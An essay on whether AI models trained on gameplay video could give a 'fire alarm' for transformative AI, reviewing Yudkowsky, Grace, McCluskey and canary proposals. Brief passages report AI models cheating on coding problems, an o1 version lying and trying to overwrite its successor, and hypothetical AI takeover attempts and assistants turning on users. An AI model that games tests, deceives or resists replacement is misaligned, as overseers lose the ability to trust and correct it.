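# Do AI models trained on gameplay video give a usable fire alarm for transformative AI?

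## What gameplay-video models are and why they might give warning

A gameplay-video model learns to act mainly from recordings of people playing video games. It outputs actions, such as key presses and mouse movements, rather than text as a chatbot does. OpenAI drew attention to this approach in 2022 with VPT, a model that learned to play the building game Minecraft from online video. Other developers have since extended the approach to many games at once and to robots.

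People who expect AI to become very powerful have long argued over whether a "fire alarm" will come first, meaning a public milestone after which everyone could agree that such AI is close and that it is time to act. A machine that learns to act by watching people seems a reasonable candidate, because much human work is on video and nobody has to write down how to do it.

Gameplay-video models have not supplied a usable alarm, and probably won't. No result so far has produced the shared agreement that an alarm requires, and public worry about AI has mostly come from other things, such as ChatGPT. The models do provide evidence on the narrower question of whether the method that taught models to write can also teach them to act, which AI forecasters should take into account.

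### Transformative AI, alarms and warning shots

The alarm would warn of transformative AI, a term from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways. One is to be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of human labour. Another is to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. He also counted AI-based surveillance or weapons, if they became the main driver of a change that large.

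Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. It is defined by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Karnofsky pointed out that an AI that greatly sped up a few important sciences could be transformative while lacking many ordinary human abilities. So AI could transform the economy while a model still played Minecraft very badly, which is a mild reason to doubt that Minecraft is the place to look for warning.

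Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced the fire alarm metaphor in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which argues that no such alarm will come. A fire alarm creates common knowledge of a possible fire. Everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving the building. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be an alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after.

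Many results are good indicators of progress but useless as fire alarms, because an indicator has to meet a much lower standard. A benchmark score is a useful indicator if it is more likely when transformative AI is near than when it is far off, and one careful reader can learn from it even if everyone else ignores it.

A warning shot differs from a fire alarm or an indicator because something goes wrong. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* defines it as an event caused by AI that greatly increases concern about existential risk, such as an AI system's failed attempt to take over a data centre. The site traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Some people reserve it for disasters with mass deaths, others include any alarming near miss, and The Option Space, a newsletter, extends it to demonstrations of capability such as ChatGPT.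 That last usage makes warning shots hard to distinguish from fire alarms, so "warning shot" here means an event that causes or nearly causes harm. A model that plays Minecraft well hurts nobody, so if it gives any warning, it does so as a fire alarm or an indicator.

### How a model learns from recorded play

The first thing most new Minecraft players do is chop at a tree. The model receives the screen as a series of still images, or frames, at twenty per second in OpenAI's set-up. For each frame, it must output an action, which specifies which keys and mouse buttons are down and how far the mouse has moved. If the model is already facing the tree, it must hold the attack button for 60 frames in a row, or three seconds, to collect one log.

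One way to learn this is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a reward. The agent presses buttons more or less at random, and when a log drops it gets a point and becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. The trouble is the first log. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), put the chance of 60 correct presses in a row at 1 in $2^{60}$, treating each frame as a coin flip between attacking and not attacking. The expected wait for such a run is $2^{61}-2$ flips, and at twenty flips a second that comes to about 3.7 billion years. (Earlier Minecraft projects often avoided the problem by giving the agent a single command that held the button down.)

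Behaviour cloning avoids this wait. The model learns from recordings of people playing to predict the player's next action from the frames so far. In symbols, it learns $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the frames up to time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action at that time. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the action the player took. For example, because people facing a tree tend to hold the button down, the model learns to do the same.

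Training a model to imitate players requires a record of their actions, which ordinary video lacks. A YouTube clip of Minecraft shows a tree losing a block but not which button the player pressed. In its announcement of VPT, OpenAI contrasted this with text, where the "action labels" are simply the next words in the sentence. A language model can therefore train on web pages as they are, while Minecraft video needs action labels first.

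An inverse dynamics model infers the missing action from the frames before and after it. It learns $p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$, where $T$ is the end of the clip, so it can use later frames. If cracks spread across the trunk in the next few frames, the player was holding down the attack button. This is much easier than behaviour cloning because the model doesn't have to infer what the player wants. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software logged their keys, trained an inverse dynamics model on those logs, and used it to label a far larger collection of online video for behaviour cloning.

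Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on something narrower. A model trained on all kinds of Minecraft video might be trained further on the opening minutes of the game, when players chop a lot of trees, or by reinforcement learning with a reward for each log. Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, which works far better when the agent already chops trees some of the time and so has successes to build on.

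Researchers also report zero-shot performance, meaning how well a model does at a task without any training on that task. For example, they might place a video-trained model in a new game world, without further training, and check whether it can collect a log. The term can mislead here because the training videos show people chopping trees thousands of times. Success shows that the model can imitate them in a new place, but it is little evidence that the model could work out how to do something nobody had filmed.

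A world model predicts what will happen next. Given a frame showing a Minecraft tree and the action "attack", it generates the trunk cracking and then the log falling. An agent can practise chopping inside those predictions without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a Minecraft agent this way in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

### Why Minecraft

Minecraft has no set goal. The player starts with nothing in a world made of blocks and can dig, build, farm, fight or explore. Every new game generates a new world, so, as Danijar Hafner told Scientific American, "you can't just memorize a specific strategy". The game is so popular that there is a huge amount of footage of it.

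Minecraft became a standard test in large part because of a 2019 contest, described in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019). Entrants had to build an agent that could find a diamond within 15 minutes of play, starting from a random spot with an empty inventory. Diamonds are rare and deep underground, and mining one requires an iron pickaxe. To make that, the player first turns logs into planks and sticks, then uses planks to make a crafting table, which allows a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe mines stone for a furnace and a better pickaxe, which mines the iron ore that the furnace smelts for the iron pickaxe. A player who dies along the way can lose everything. The organisers judged it "practically impossible" for an agent to find a diamond by naive random exploration, so they gave smaller rewards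 for the items along the chain and released over 60 million frames of human play with the actions recorded.

How far an agent gets along the chain also gives some indication of how long a sequence of actions it can complete. Baker and colleagues timed proficient players and found that they took a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make a crafting table, and 2.3 minutes, or about 2,790 actions, to make stone tools. A diamond pickaxe, one step past the diamond, usually took them more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Progress along the chain is weaker evidence of planning, because the recipe is fixed and many online videos show people following it.

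### Reasons to expect a signal, and reasons not to

The main reason to watch these models is an analogy with text. Language models learned to write by predicting the next word across a large part of the internet, and that training also gave them abilities nobody had designed in. If predicting the next action across the internet's video works similarly, models have an enormous amount of material from which to learn how to do things, and a Minecraft agent is an early, clumsy version of what could become a general agent.

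The other reason these models might give warning is their controls. OpenAI's agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, including to navigate menus and drag items, and Baker and colleagues named computer use as a natural next application. Much office work is done with the same controls, so this research bears more directly on Karnofsky's wages criterion than work on Go did. Alex, a founder of the start-up Pantograph, which has trained its own Minecraft model on video, also expects the method to carry over to "robots in the real world (which are really just another video game)".

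There is some evidence that the recipe works outside games. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used inverse dynamics to extract training data for computer use from public screen recordings. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the start-up Standard Intelligence describes doing the same on a far larger scale. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of recordings, and trained its model FDM-1 on part of that collection. FDM-1 can shape a gear in the 3D design program Blender, and it steered a car around a block in San Francisco after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data.

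This is the best evidence so far that video may teach models to act as text taught them to write, though it consists of demonstrations chosen by Standard Intelligence, which presents office work in finance and engineering as the aim. In the company's tests, automatically labelled video worked better than hand-labelled data for teaching mouse control and the use of on-screen menus, but the model learned typing and verbal tasks more slowly from it. The company attributes this to noise in the labels. Whatever the cause, the slower learning seems important because words are a large part of most office jobs.

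However, games are unusually easy for AI agents to learn from. A computer can run as many copies of a game as the budget allows, and an agent that dies can start again. Guss and colleagues noted that OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had used more than 11,000 years of play, and that AlphaStar had used 200 years of StarCraft II. Real jobs such as bookkeeping don't allow that much trial and error. Games also keep score, whereas "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books", as Moufarek and Bolton of Google DeepMind write in *From Atari to EVE Online* (2026). Learning from video weakens this objection, since an agent that starts from human habits needs less trial and error and can make some progress without a score. But the hardest Minecraft results still needed a stage of reinforcement learning with handmade rewards.

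Training on video also requires recordings of the activity. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft footage by keyword search and thought they could collect more than a million. Few occupations have nearly as much footage. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI: Learning to Play Minecraft with Video PreTraining* wrote that the models seem able to do anything with enough scale, "but the data dictates the domains where this is possible". Work done on a screen may be suitable, since people have posted years of coding and film editing and key presses can usually be inferred from the screen, but physical work such as plumbing has no key presses to infer.

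Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, has a more basic doubt. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he called the field's years of reinforcement learning on games "a bit of a misstep". He had wanted something more like an accountant and "just didn't see how games add up to it". His own project at the time, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, failed because rewards came too rarely to learn from, and he concluded that language models had to come first. Gameplay-video models are designed to get around rare rewards, but his point about order still applies. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, so AI may well reach office work by that route while gameplay-video models are still improving at games, in which case their warning would come too late.

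Most of the information about timing therefore comes from transfer to tasks outside games. We would expect Minecraft scores to rise whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty, because gameplay footage is plentiful and models can easily practise in the game. If a model learned mainly from games and then did paid work it had never practised, that would be much harder to explain if transformative AI were still thirty years away.

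### Whether anyone has proposed it as the alarm

No prominent researcher, forecaster or laboratory appears to have proposed learning from gameplay video as the fire alarm. Repeated searches found only related ideas, though a forum comment proposing it may well exist. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a post that goes through thirteen ways an alarm might or might not sound, includes video games once, with the alarm being a game character that misbehaves badly enough to hurt the company that owns the game. The post gives that scenario a probability of 8%. *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations* recommends Minecraft for raising awareness of AI safety because nearly everyone knows the game, and uses it to show an agent pursuing a goal badly. The LessWrong thread on VPT is where one might most expect to find the idea. Readers there were impressed, and one guessed that pre-trained models for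 most kinds of data weren't far off, but none of them called it an alarm.

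## The argument that AI will have no fire alarm

Yudkowsky wrote his 2017 essay against the common excuse that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He argued that this was in practice a plan to wait for some unspecified event after which everyone would know it was time to start. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that if we learned aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing straight away, or at least worry that we couldn't think of anything to do.

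He thought the event people were waiting for would never come. People in a group hesitate to act on a danger until they know others will think it reasonable to act, and in his view no AI milestone short of AGI itself can give them that knowledge.

### The smoke-filled room

The evidence about groups comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room and, after a few minutes, began letting white smoke in through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two other participants, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke.

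Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report it, independently of the others, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups ($1 - 0.25^3$). Someone did in only three of the eight groups (38%). Only one of those 24 people reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. Of the students sitting with two calm actors, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky's essay gives these figures correctly. Eight groups is a small sample, but he wrote that he had read several replications and variations and that the effect was large.

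Afterwards, the students who had stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested it was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all the students said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. People hide their worry to avoid looking panicky, and when they check how others are reacting, they mistake the others' hidden worry for calm. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead.

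Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is poor evidence of fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there had been a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much stronger evidence. If people ignored smoke because they thought a fire was too unlikely, they would be even more likely to ignore alarms. Yudkowsky concluded that alarms work by making it common knowledge that leaving is now acceptable.

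He offered a test for whether readers have the same problem with AI. A reader might think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on what should be done about it. If acting then feels much easier, the reader's hesitation had little to do with uncertainty about the date.

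### Why a milestone would not settle it

In the rest of the essay, Yudkowsky argued that AI progress can't produce this kind of agreement. He began with inventors such as Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky granted that people also said "decades away" when it really was decades away. Because experts say this in both cases, he argued, we learn very little from hearing it.

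These examples are weaker than they look because Yudkowsky picked two famous misjudgements and didn't count the inventors who judged well. Fermi's 90% also left a one in ten chance that he was wrong, which is enough to act on when the result could be an atomic bomb. But the argument relies only on the point that even the people closest to a technology can be badly wrong a few years beforehand, and the examples do show that.

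People further from the work are worse at predicting when a technology will arrive. Its arrival depends on what the best-informed people know, and almost everyone else has only average knowledge. Fermi had changed his mind well before his reactor ran in Chicago, but such a reactor probably still seemed fifty years off to most physicists outside the project. Some respected intellectuals still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew.

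Researchers also judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. That feeling never changes, even as their tools improve, because companies pay them to do whatever is currently difficult. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural network result has to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

At a conference, he had also asked a panel of well-known researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because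 it's too big", "it" is the trophy.) The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the prediction had not failed. He was more interested in the panel's silence, because he thought anyone with a model good enough to rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to name things that won't happen in two years. He concluded that the panelists had no real model and had been expressing a socially acceptable attitude.

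A survey of 352 machine learning researchers, run by Katja Grace and colleagues, also supported his argument. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The order of the questions may explain part of this gap, since the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several specific jobs. Even so, a difference of 77 years suggests that few respondents had worked out a forecast.

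The last step in the argument is that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive feats AI achieves will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success is therefore evidence both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than it looked, and sceptics can always choose the second explanation. Yudkowsky thought that explanation was mostly right for Deep Blue's victory at chess and mostly wrong for AlphaGo's at Go, but he couldn't prove either judgment.

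This objection applies especially to Minecraft, because sceptics can always answer that the training videos showed the recipe. If a fire alarm must be a result that nobody can reasonably dismiss, no score in the game would be enough.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who helped run that survey, wrote the most thorough answer to Yudkowsky, *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She agrees "forcefully" with about half of his essay. She disagrees with him about how fire alarms work and whether it matters much if AI lacks one, but she doesn't predict that AI will have one.

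People often ignore real fire alarms. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing as well. A participant who was alone got up to investigate, while those sitting with calm actors stayed put. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then left very quickly when a fire warden told them to. She also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. All ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

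Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Grace partly concedes. The researchers never wrote up the filmed rerun, and she isn't sure why the diners stayed. She also quotes a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms in places such as an airport and a hospital, but some of those alarms may have been drills, or in buildings where the alarm goes off all the time.

Still, the examples are a problem for the common knowledge theory. If you know that people sometimes sit through alarms, you can't be sure that everyone else agrees it is fine to leave. Perhaps an alarm only has to make embarrassment less likely, which Grace accepts. But then its effect is a matter of degree, and many other things could also make embarrassment less likely to some degree.

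She thinks fire alarms help in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, which is what happened in nearly all the stories she found of alarms saving lives. They make a horrible noise that gives even the calmest person a reason to go outside. In schools and dormitories the fire brigade enforces them, so staying inside means an argument. They also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement, so someone who gets up because of a bell is less likely to look nervous than someone who gets up because of a faint smell. For AI, she suggests that "have you seen GPT-3 though?" provides this kind of evidence better than saying that AI seems scary.

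Grace's second argument is that people have taken many dangers seriously without an alarm. Concern about genetic engineering began with a few scientists and grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists opposed them until the end. Several countries banned ozone-destroying chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but the academy was studying the question because a smaller group was already worried. Even the bombing of Hiroshima may not have been an alarm, because although it was very public, Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

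In her account, concern normally grows through conversation. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, taking care not to sound worried. Someone else says yes, it might be smoke, and a third person goes to look. People show a little more concern each time someone else does, until they leave or relax. In a larger crowd, somebody eventually risks looking silly by walking out, and each person who leaves makes it less embarrassing for the next. People who look foolish early on therefore serve much of the purpose that Yudkowsky assigns to the alarm.

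Grace isn't certain that groups underreact. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire have more information between them than one person does, and in these experiments they were right that there was no fire. Shame about looking frightened is also an incomplete explanation. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure, and they were slower to help if they thought four other people could hear it too. Those other people couldn't see them, so there was no audience to look foolish in front of. Grace guesses that people dislike standing out in general, whether by fleeing smoke or wearing a cape, and that this still makes them somewhat too cautious about raising an alarm.

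### What survives of Yudkowsky's case

The prediction that no milestone would produce agreement that AGI is imminent has held up well. AISafety.info lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars as feats people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now done all of them without producing that agreement. Grace's reply also does little to weaken Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting confident long forecasts, since she argues mainly about how people respond to danger and says little about how well they predict technology.

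His account of why alarms work is weaker. Common knowledge may be part of it, but authority and noise seem to matter at least as much, and people had to build those into the system beforehand. So we shouldn't expect an AI result to act as an alarm just because it is impressive.

Yudkowsky also expected us to remain in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end, and this now looks about half right. Experts do still disagree about how far away AGI is. But worrying about it in public has become far more respectable since 2017, helped by ChatGPT and by warnings from leading researchers, and that happened gradually, much as Grace described. (Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might eventually become blatant enough for people to say AGI was ten years off.)

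Yudkowsky's actions since then fit her model fairly well. Shortly before he and Nate Soares published their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he told Semafor that people have "a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded (Albergotti 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). In the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* reports that speaking openly seemed to be working with politicians and national security professionals. Another page, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that future warnings are unlikely to be clear. He has therefore kept his original prediction while relying on people who are willing to speak out first.

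The strongest remaining point in Yudkowsky's favour is that gradual concern is enough only if it grows faster than the danger. Some of Grace's own examples are not very encouraging. The world responded to Covid late and unevenly, and is still arguing about climate change decades after scientists raised it. Grace wrote in a footnote that she suspected coordinated action on AI would come too late. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong analysis of possible AI disasters, similarly finds it quite plausible that none of them would lead to an adequate response.

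To count as a fire alarm on Yudkowsky's account, a gameplay-video model would have to convince nearly everyone at once, and we can be fairly confident that none will. On Grace's account, it only has to give worried people something to point to. A video of an AI playing a game that millions know could do that, though a chatbot that anyone can try probably does it better.

### McCluskey's scenarios

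The blogger Peter McCluskey tried to make the question more concrete in *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, also from 2021. He defined a fire alarm roughly as something that causes 90% of AI researchers to sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, sounded at the time. This standard is much easier to meet than Yudkowsky's because it leaves out the public and doesn't require anyone to know what others think.

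McCluskey gave each scenario a probability, which he said he had more or less made up and did not plan to defend. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because the scenarios can overlap. He also gave 15% to some other kind of alarm, and 25% to there being no alarm and no interesting story about why.

| Scenario | Probability | Related outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers come to agree on the danger | 15% | |
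| Investors put billions into brand new AI companies | 20% for a valid alarm | 15% for a false alarm |
| AI companies spend around $100 billion on computing in one year | 20% for a valid alarm | 10% for a false alarm |
| Military leaders expect human-level AI in 5 to 10 years, given a huge effort | 8% | |
| Self-rewriting malware gets out of hand | 10% for an alarm | 60% for major incidents that don't become an alarm about AI |
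| AI assistants visibly turn on their users or employers | 30% for an alarm | 30% for well-publicised incidents without a clear alarm |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test, and people conclude that it is safe | 5% | |

The scenarios about money have largely come true. In 2024 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product, raised $1 billion, and in 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion within months of its founding. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, told investors in early 2026 that it planned well over $100 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on servers and data centres. Nobody can tell yet whether these are valid alarms, because that depends on how soon AGI follows. But they have not worked as alarms in the social sense. Heavy investment can mean that AGI is close, that investors expect good profits from something more modest, or that there is a bubble. McCluskey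 himself expected some of the excitement to come from people who wanted investors' money.

McCluskey's scenario about expert opinion has come partly true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, have become prominent in voicing concern about AI, and in 2023 many industry leaders signed a statement about the risk of extinction from it. McCluskey imagined that by the late 2020s no major news organisation would be willing to deny that AI was an important near-term risk. That seems closer than it did in 2021, but probably fewer than 90% of researchers would meet his definition. In the survey that Grace cites in her reply, the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. That is a serious risk, but a researcher who gave that estimate could still sound fairly relaxed.

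The response to misbehaving AI assistants has so far been consistent with the view that there will be no clear alarm. *Will there be warning shots?* lists Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems and a version of OpenAI's o1 lying and trying to overwrite its successor. People who already worried about AI found these cases very alarming, but many others treated them as faults for the companies to fix.

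McCluskey's Turing test scenario, which he thought unlikely, also looks good in hindsight. He imagined a model that could pass for a human applicant and get remote jobs at leading technology companies, but could rarely keep one for more than a few weeks. People would take this as proof that humans have abilities software can't match. Chatbots that hold convincing conversations have had some of that effect, because their users also see their mistakes.

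Nobody had agreed beforehand on what should follow in any of these cases. For example, a company could spend $100 billion in a year without any regulator, laboratory or group of researchers having promised to respond. Grace advised anyone who thinks alarms are important to build one by choosing a measurable benchmark early, before there is social pressure to explain it away, and getting people with authority to agree on what precautions to take when AI reaches it.

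## Proposals for finding warning signs in advance

Grace's advice to choose a benchmark early doesn't cover how to choose it. People who have worked on this question mostly talk about canaries, named after the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air would affect the birds first. A canary is an indicator, and unlike Yudkowsky's fire alarm, it doesn't have to create common knowledge.

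### A map of milestones

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed the most systematic method, which starts from an event people want to be warned about, such as the automation of half of all jobs.

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. Nobody is trained to know the route to human-level AI, so the interviewer asks about things the experts do know. A machine learning researcher might describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist might describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone.
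2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though it doesn't guarantee it. If discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, the group votes.
3. The group looks for milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or for a bottleneck that everything beyond it depends on. These are the canaries, because progress on one of them suggests that several other advances could follow.

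They tried this out on "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The 34 milestones, from grammar to common sense, came from interviews with 25 experts, who answered questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included philosophers, psychologists and a specialist in animal cognition.

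One of the resulting canaries is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new environments and tasks. This is the part of the map around it:

| Progress on | Helps with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | Flexible memory | An agent can't store everything it sees in full, so it needs a compressed version |
| Flexible memory | Reinterpreting old data | The agent has to retrieve what it stored and alter it |
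| Flexible memory | Learning continually, and from changing data | The agent has to revise what it stored as new data comes in |
| Flexible memory | Navigating "brittle" environments | Rewards come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to remember both |
| Flexible memory | Reasoning by analogy | The agent has to recall earlier observations in order to compare them |

The other two canaries are abstract representations themselves and "positing unobservables", which means using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as someone's intentions.

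The map is much less authoritative than the method, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves instead of convening a panel. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, the workshop version from a year earlier, used the same interviews but identified only two canaries, omitting the one about unobservables. They acknowledged this and called their map one of many possible ones. But since the same two people produced different lists from the same interviews, a panel could easily produce another.

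### Where video and games would go

The 34 milestones don't include learning from video or playing games. The closest match is navigating brittle environments, described as irregular and complex places without clear rewards or quick feedback. Finding a diamond in Minecraft is a fair example, at least when the agent gets no handmade rewards for collecting items along the way. "Learning in simulation" roughly covers agents that practise inside a world model, and "cross-domain generalization" would cover a model that learned from games and then controlled a robot.

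In the part of the map shown above, an arrow points to brittle environments. So a model doing well in Minecraft would be a sign that flexible memory had probably already improved, but it would give no particular reason to expect a burst of other advances. Even the inference about memory is shaky for gameplay-video models, since a model that has seen thousands of players follow the recipe may need much less memory than one that had to discover it. Transfer from games to other work looks like a better candidate, though Cremer and Whittlestone didn't pick it as a canary either.

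Their canaries are also hard to use because nobody can tell when an AI system has reached one. There is no agreed test for flexible memory, for example, and researchers could argue for years about whether a given model has it. AI systems have already reached several milestones that the map places after abstract representations, including grammar and a good deal of mathematical reasoning, but people never agreed that AI had achieved abstract representations.

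### Etzioni's list

Cremer and Whittlestone took the idea from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought fears of superintelligence were overblown. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he proposed four canaries that anyone could recognise:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, including choosing what to learn and collecting and labelling the data.
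- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors, as well as reading scans.
- Limited versions of the Turing test, such as a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He explicitly ruled out games. In his view, most of the intelligence in a system that plays Go, poker or the shooting game Quake 3 comes from the people who framed the problem and designed the solution, so extending a success to another task takes years of work. This objection applies less to gameplay-video models, since the same training method can in principle work for any game with enough footage. It still partly applies where engineers have written the rewards by hand.

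Etzioni left the full Turing test off his list because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. A LessWrong post, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, raises much the same objection to his canaries. It agrees that AI able to do a doctor's whole job would mean human-level AI was close, but questions waiting until then to prepare. Etzioni wrote that there would be "ample time" after a canary collapsed to design off-switches and decide on red lines. The post argues that preparation could take many years, and compares his position to funding disease control only after a local outbreak starts to spread.

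This objection seems right about AI doctors and about AI that sets its own learning problems, since both would need very general abilities. It is less convincing about self-driving cars and chatbots. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aryeh Englander pointed out that people would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before deploying self-driving cars and AI doctors, so some preparation would happen along the way. Chatbots have held substantive conversations since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, less than three years after Etzioni's article. That warning sign probably did appear early enough to be useful, but nobody had agreed on how to respond to it.

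### Milestones based on real work

A 2023 forum post on choosing better milestones argued that people keep replacing the question they care about with one that is easier to score. They asked when a computer would play good chess because they wanted to know when one would reason, but chess turned out not to require general reasoning. Similarly, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but lacked skills that a practising lawyer needs, such as sticking to known facts.

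A system can also meet a milestone without having the ability the milestone was meant to detect. In 1984, a program called Racter was credited with a book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which was largely nonsense and interested people only because a computer had written it. Anyone using "the first book by an AI" as a warning sign would have seen it about forty years too early.

The post therefore preferred tasks that somebody would pay for. One proposal was to take a random sample of open problems in public software projects and count how many of an AI's fixes the maintainers accept. Another was to measure the share of jobs on a freelance marketplace that an AI could complete, and a third was to send a robot into unfamiliar houses to do the laundry and cook a meal. Results on these tasks are harder to fake than a game score. But once AI can do a kind of job cheaply, people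 stop advertising it, so the jobs left are the ones AI can't do, and an AI's score may never rise much.

It also warned against counting achievements. A robot that won at skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming might appear close to mastering every Olympic sport, even if it had never played on a team. Counting the games a model can play has the same problem. We may learn little more from fifty games that all reward quick reactions to what is on the screen than from five, and we would learn more from a single game that needed a plan the model had never watched anyone carry out.

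Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries might give early warning but would be hard to observe. Etzioni's are easier to observe, but two of them would probably come late. Paid work is closest to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI, so it may not give much notice.

### Five tests for a usable alarm

Putting these proposals and objections together with the arguments of Yudkowsky and Grace gives five tests for a usable alarm:

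1. Someone named the milestone in advance.
2. It is much more likely to happen if transformative AI is near than if it isn't.
3. It comes early enough for people to prepare.
4. People outside the laboratory can see it, and it is hard to dispute.
5. People with authority have agreed on what they will do when it happens.

Naming the milestone in advance is important because almost any result can look either pivotal or unimportant once it has happened. The milestone also needs a date, since otherwise nobody can say that it was missed.

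How early a warning needs to come depends on what preparation is needed. Cremer and Whittlestone noted that their method assumes some delay between a canary and the development it warns of, and that in some cases this delay could be very short. They favoured a low threshold because monitoring a few false canaries does less harm than missing a real one. A low threshold is sensible for researchers deciding what to monitor but riskier for a public alarm, because people stop responding to an alarm that keeps going off.

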